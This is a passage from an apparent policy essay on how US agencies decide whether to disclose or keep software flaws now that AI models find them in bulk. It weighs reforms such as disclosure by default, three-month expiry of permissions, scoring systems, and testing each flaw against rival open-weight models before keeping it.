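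Independent experts may lose access to the best test results, and without them they can hardly check the board's guesses about rivals. A letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government, to stop publishing its findings.

### Whether a reported flaw could reach American hackers

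The published descriptions of Gold Eagle mention no barrier between the clearinghouse and the NSA's codebreakers. *Policy Pulse* complained in June that the order set up no process for telling defenders about flaws. That criticism is now partly out of date, because Wiley Rein reports that Gold Eagle discloses flaws to vendors through VINCE. It is still unclear who else in the government sees the flaws before vendors do.

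The equities charter offers little protection here. Agencies must "appropriately safeguard" information about flaws that outsiders have found, and should encourage the finders to disclose them. But the charter exempts "publicly known" flaws, and a flaw counts as publicly known as soon as Gold Eagle tells the vendor about it.

The strongest legal limit may be the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the White House cites as the basis for Gold Eagle. Agencies may use information that companies share under the act only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems and investigating certain crimes. Ordinary foreign spying is not listed, though an agency might argue that hacking a foreign service protects American systems. Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the act covers everything they do with Gold Eagle, and noted that the act would expire on 30 September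 2026 unless Congress renewed it. An official told The Record that without renewal the project would be "fundamentally challenged".

A direct rule would be better. The White House could forbid agencies from offensively using any flaw they learned of from Gold Eagle, at least until a patch had been available for a fixed period. Companies report to Gold Eagle voluntarily, and many will stop if they suspect that their reports help the NSA break into their customers' computers.

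One objection is that the NSA may find the same flaw on its own and lose the use of it because somebody else reported it. The agency could guard against this by registering a dated cryptographic hash of each discovery with the board, as Anthropic has done publicly for its unpatched flaws. If the hash is older than the company's report, the NSA's hackers did not get the flaw from Gold Eagle. Enforcement would be harder, because somebody outside the NSA would have to check the records.

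### Calls to change the equities process

Healey and Daniel, the most notable critics of the present process, call for "moving beyond" it in *After the Flood*. They recall that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor, so a new process could have allies inside the agency.

Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) also calls for an updated equities process, and the company presented its ideas at a White House consultation in June. Rapid7 sells security products, so it benefits when governments treat AI-found flaws as urgent. The document's summary does not describe how the new process should work. Others have made more specific proposals, several of them before AI could search large programs for flaws.

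President Obama's review group recommended **disclosure by default** in 2013, as EPIC recounts, and the charter already favours it in principle. A stronger version would require the agency to tell the vendor about a flaw unless the board voted within, say, 30 days to keep it secret. If an overworked Treasury failed to reply, that would no longer help the NSA keep the flaw.

Vendors might not welcome a mass disclosure. Maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, according to *Policy Pulse*. An agency that sent 1,000 more at once would add to their backlog. It could send them gradually, starting with the most urgent, but it would still be keeping the remaining flaws secret in the meantime, so agencies would have to promise not to use them.

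Reporting flaws also does little for old products that nobody maintains. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a coordinated national and international effort that includes infrastructure operators and emergency responders as well as vendors. Operators can at least disconnect or shield machines that nobody will patch.

**Shorter expiry dates.** The board could let permission to keep a flaw lapse after three months unless it voted to renew. In the earlier example, a rival's model catches up after seven months, and waiting for the yearly review left a net loss of about 13 units, where one unit is a month's worth of intelligence. With three-month permissions, a review at month nine would cut the loss to about four units. If the board also reviewed flaws whenever a much better model appeared, it could stop keeping the flaw at month seven, with a gain of 3.6 units.

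Quarterly reviews would mean about 17 decisions a month for a stock of 50 flaws, which the board could manage, but about 333 for a stock of 1,000. Agencies would also object that some operations take more than three months to prepare, and a short deadline might push them to use an exploit hastily. The board could grant a longer period for a named operation, provided it reviewed the flaw whenever a rival's model caught up.

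If there were too many flaws to review individually, the board would have to set rules for whole classes of them. It could order agencies to disclose any flaw in a common browser that a publicly available model can find, and let them withhold flaws in equipment that only a foreign military uses. If such rules settled 960 of 1,000 cases, the board would have 12 minutes for each of the remaining 40.

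Sorting flaws into classes can hide dangerous combinations, though. Rapid7 points out that attackers often chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which severity scores can miss. A rule that let agencies keep "minor" browser flaws could leave all the flaws needed for a good exploit unfixed. Rapid7 wants public flaw records to show which flaws attackers could combine, and the board would need the same information about the flaws it holds.

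*Developing an Objective, Repeatable Scoring System for a Vulnerability Equities Process* (Romanosky, 2019) proposed a **scoring system** soon after the charter came out. Scores would supply the weights that the charter lacks, so two boards that gave the same answers about a flaw would reach the same decision. Software could also rank thousands of flaws so that people could examine the closest cases.

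To test whether a score is repeatable, two groups of officials could separately rate the same 50 flaws and compare their ratings. If they disagreed on half of them, the score would be no more than opinion. Even a repeatable score can be wrong. The NSA would supply the figure for intelligence value, and a small change in the estimated rediscovery rate can reverse the result, as the difference between RAND's rate and Harvard's did. Officials should record their estimates and check them later. For example, if they gave each of 100 flaws a 5% chance of rediscovery within a year and others found 30 in that time, they should raise their estimates.

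Willcockson, in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, argued that Congress should write the process into law and make coordinated disclosure the default. Agencies would then be legally required to follow the default, and a president could not quietly reverse it. Congress considered a narrower bill, the PATCH Act of 2017, but did not pass it.

Laws are slow to change, and AI has made some of the charter's definitions look dated within nine years. Congress could write the default, the board's membership and the reporting duties into law, and leave deadlines and technical definitions to rules that the board updates every year. It would also have to limit the secret exemptions, or agencies could obey the law while exempting their most valuable flaws from it.

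Better reporting would be worthwhile even without the other proposals. Joyce said in 2017 that more than 90% of flaws were disclosed, according to The Washington Times (2017), but that percentage is even less useful now that AI finds so many. An agency that finds 10,000 flaws and discloses 95% of them keeps 500, about ten times Healey's estimate of the whole American stock. Congress should ask how many flaws agencies keep, how many of those AI found and how long agencies have had them.

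### Testing a flaw before keeping it

The most useful new reform might be to require an agency, before keeping a flaw, to search the product with AI models that rivals can get, without giving the models any hints about the flaw. Agencies could already run this test voluntarily. If any run found the flaw, the agency would have to disclose it or explain to the board why rivals would not find it too.

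Suitable models are easy to get. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find new flaws in real software. British and American government testers judged it much worse at hacking than the best models but better than GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model. An agency should download the model, since running searches on a Chinese company's servers would show China where the agency was looking.

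A few failed searches would prove very little. If a model has a chance p of finding the flaw on each run, the probability that it misses in all n runs is (1 − p)^n. After 20 misses, p could still plausibly be as high as 14%. At that rate, a rival that also ran the model 20 times would be 95% likely to find the flaw. After 300 misses, the agency can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%. If so, a rival with 20 runs would have at most an 18% chance of finding it.

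But a determined rival could also run the model 300 times, and the agency would need about 4,500 runs to get the same assurance against that rival. Carlini and colleagues paid less than $20 a run for their searches of OpenBSD. At that price, 4,500 runs would cost less than $90,000, which is little compared with an exploit worth $2 million. The agency can also use one set of searches to test every flaw it holds in that product.

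The agency would have to repeat the test as models improve. Alibaba released a stronger preview model within days of Kimi K3's release, and Semafor puts the best open models less than a year behind the leading ones. Also testing with Mythos or another leading American model would give some warning of what Chinese models may find next. If the best American model finds a flaw easily, Chinese models may find it within months.

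An agency could also cheat by choosing a weak model or poor instructions, so CISA or another defensive agency should run the test, or at least choose the models. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA are already measuring new models in secret under the executive order, and the test could build on that work. However, the testers would need to know which flaws the NSA holds, so those flaws could leak from one more place.

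### The case for keeping some flaws

Agencies still have reasons to keep some flaws secret. The charter's drafters argued that hacking is sometimes the only way to understand a much bigger threat, or to discover that a foreign service has already broken into important American systems. An agency that watches Chinese hackers from inside their network may learn about attacks on thousands of companies. Disclosing the flaw it used to get in may protect people from that flaw but stop the agency from learning about many others.

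A person close to Anthropic defended the company's work with the NSA to the Financial Times, arguing that rivals will use AI for attacks whatever the United States does and that "the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack". That is a fair reason for the agency to learn what Mythos can do, but a weaker one for leaving American computers open to the flaws Mythos finds, because the NSA can learn from a flaw and still report it.

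The backlog of patches provides a better argument for keeping flaws secret. If a vendor already has hundreds of serious reports waiting, one more may protect nobody for months, and the NSA could use the flaw in the meantime with little added risk to the public. This argument applies only to flaws that would have waited even if reported. A vendor can move a flaw to the front of the queue if the NSA warns that a foreign service could soon find it.

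Keeping a flaw is easiest to defend when few Americans use the product, thousands of searches with good models have missed the flaw, and the agency has a specific target in mind. AI weakens the case for keeping other flaws in reserve, because a flaw that a model can find again next month is easy for the agency to replace and probably easy for a rival to find.
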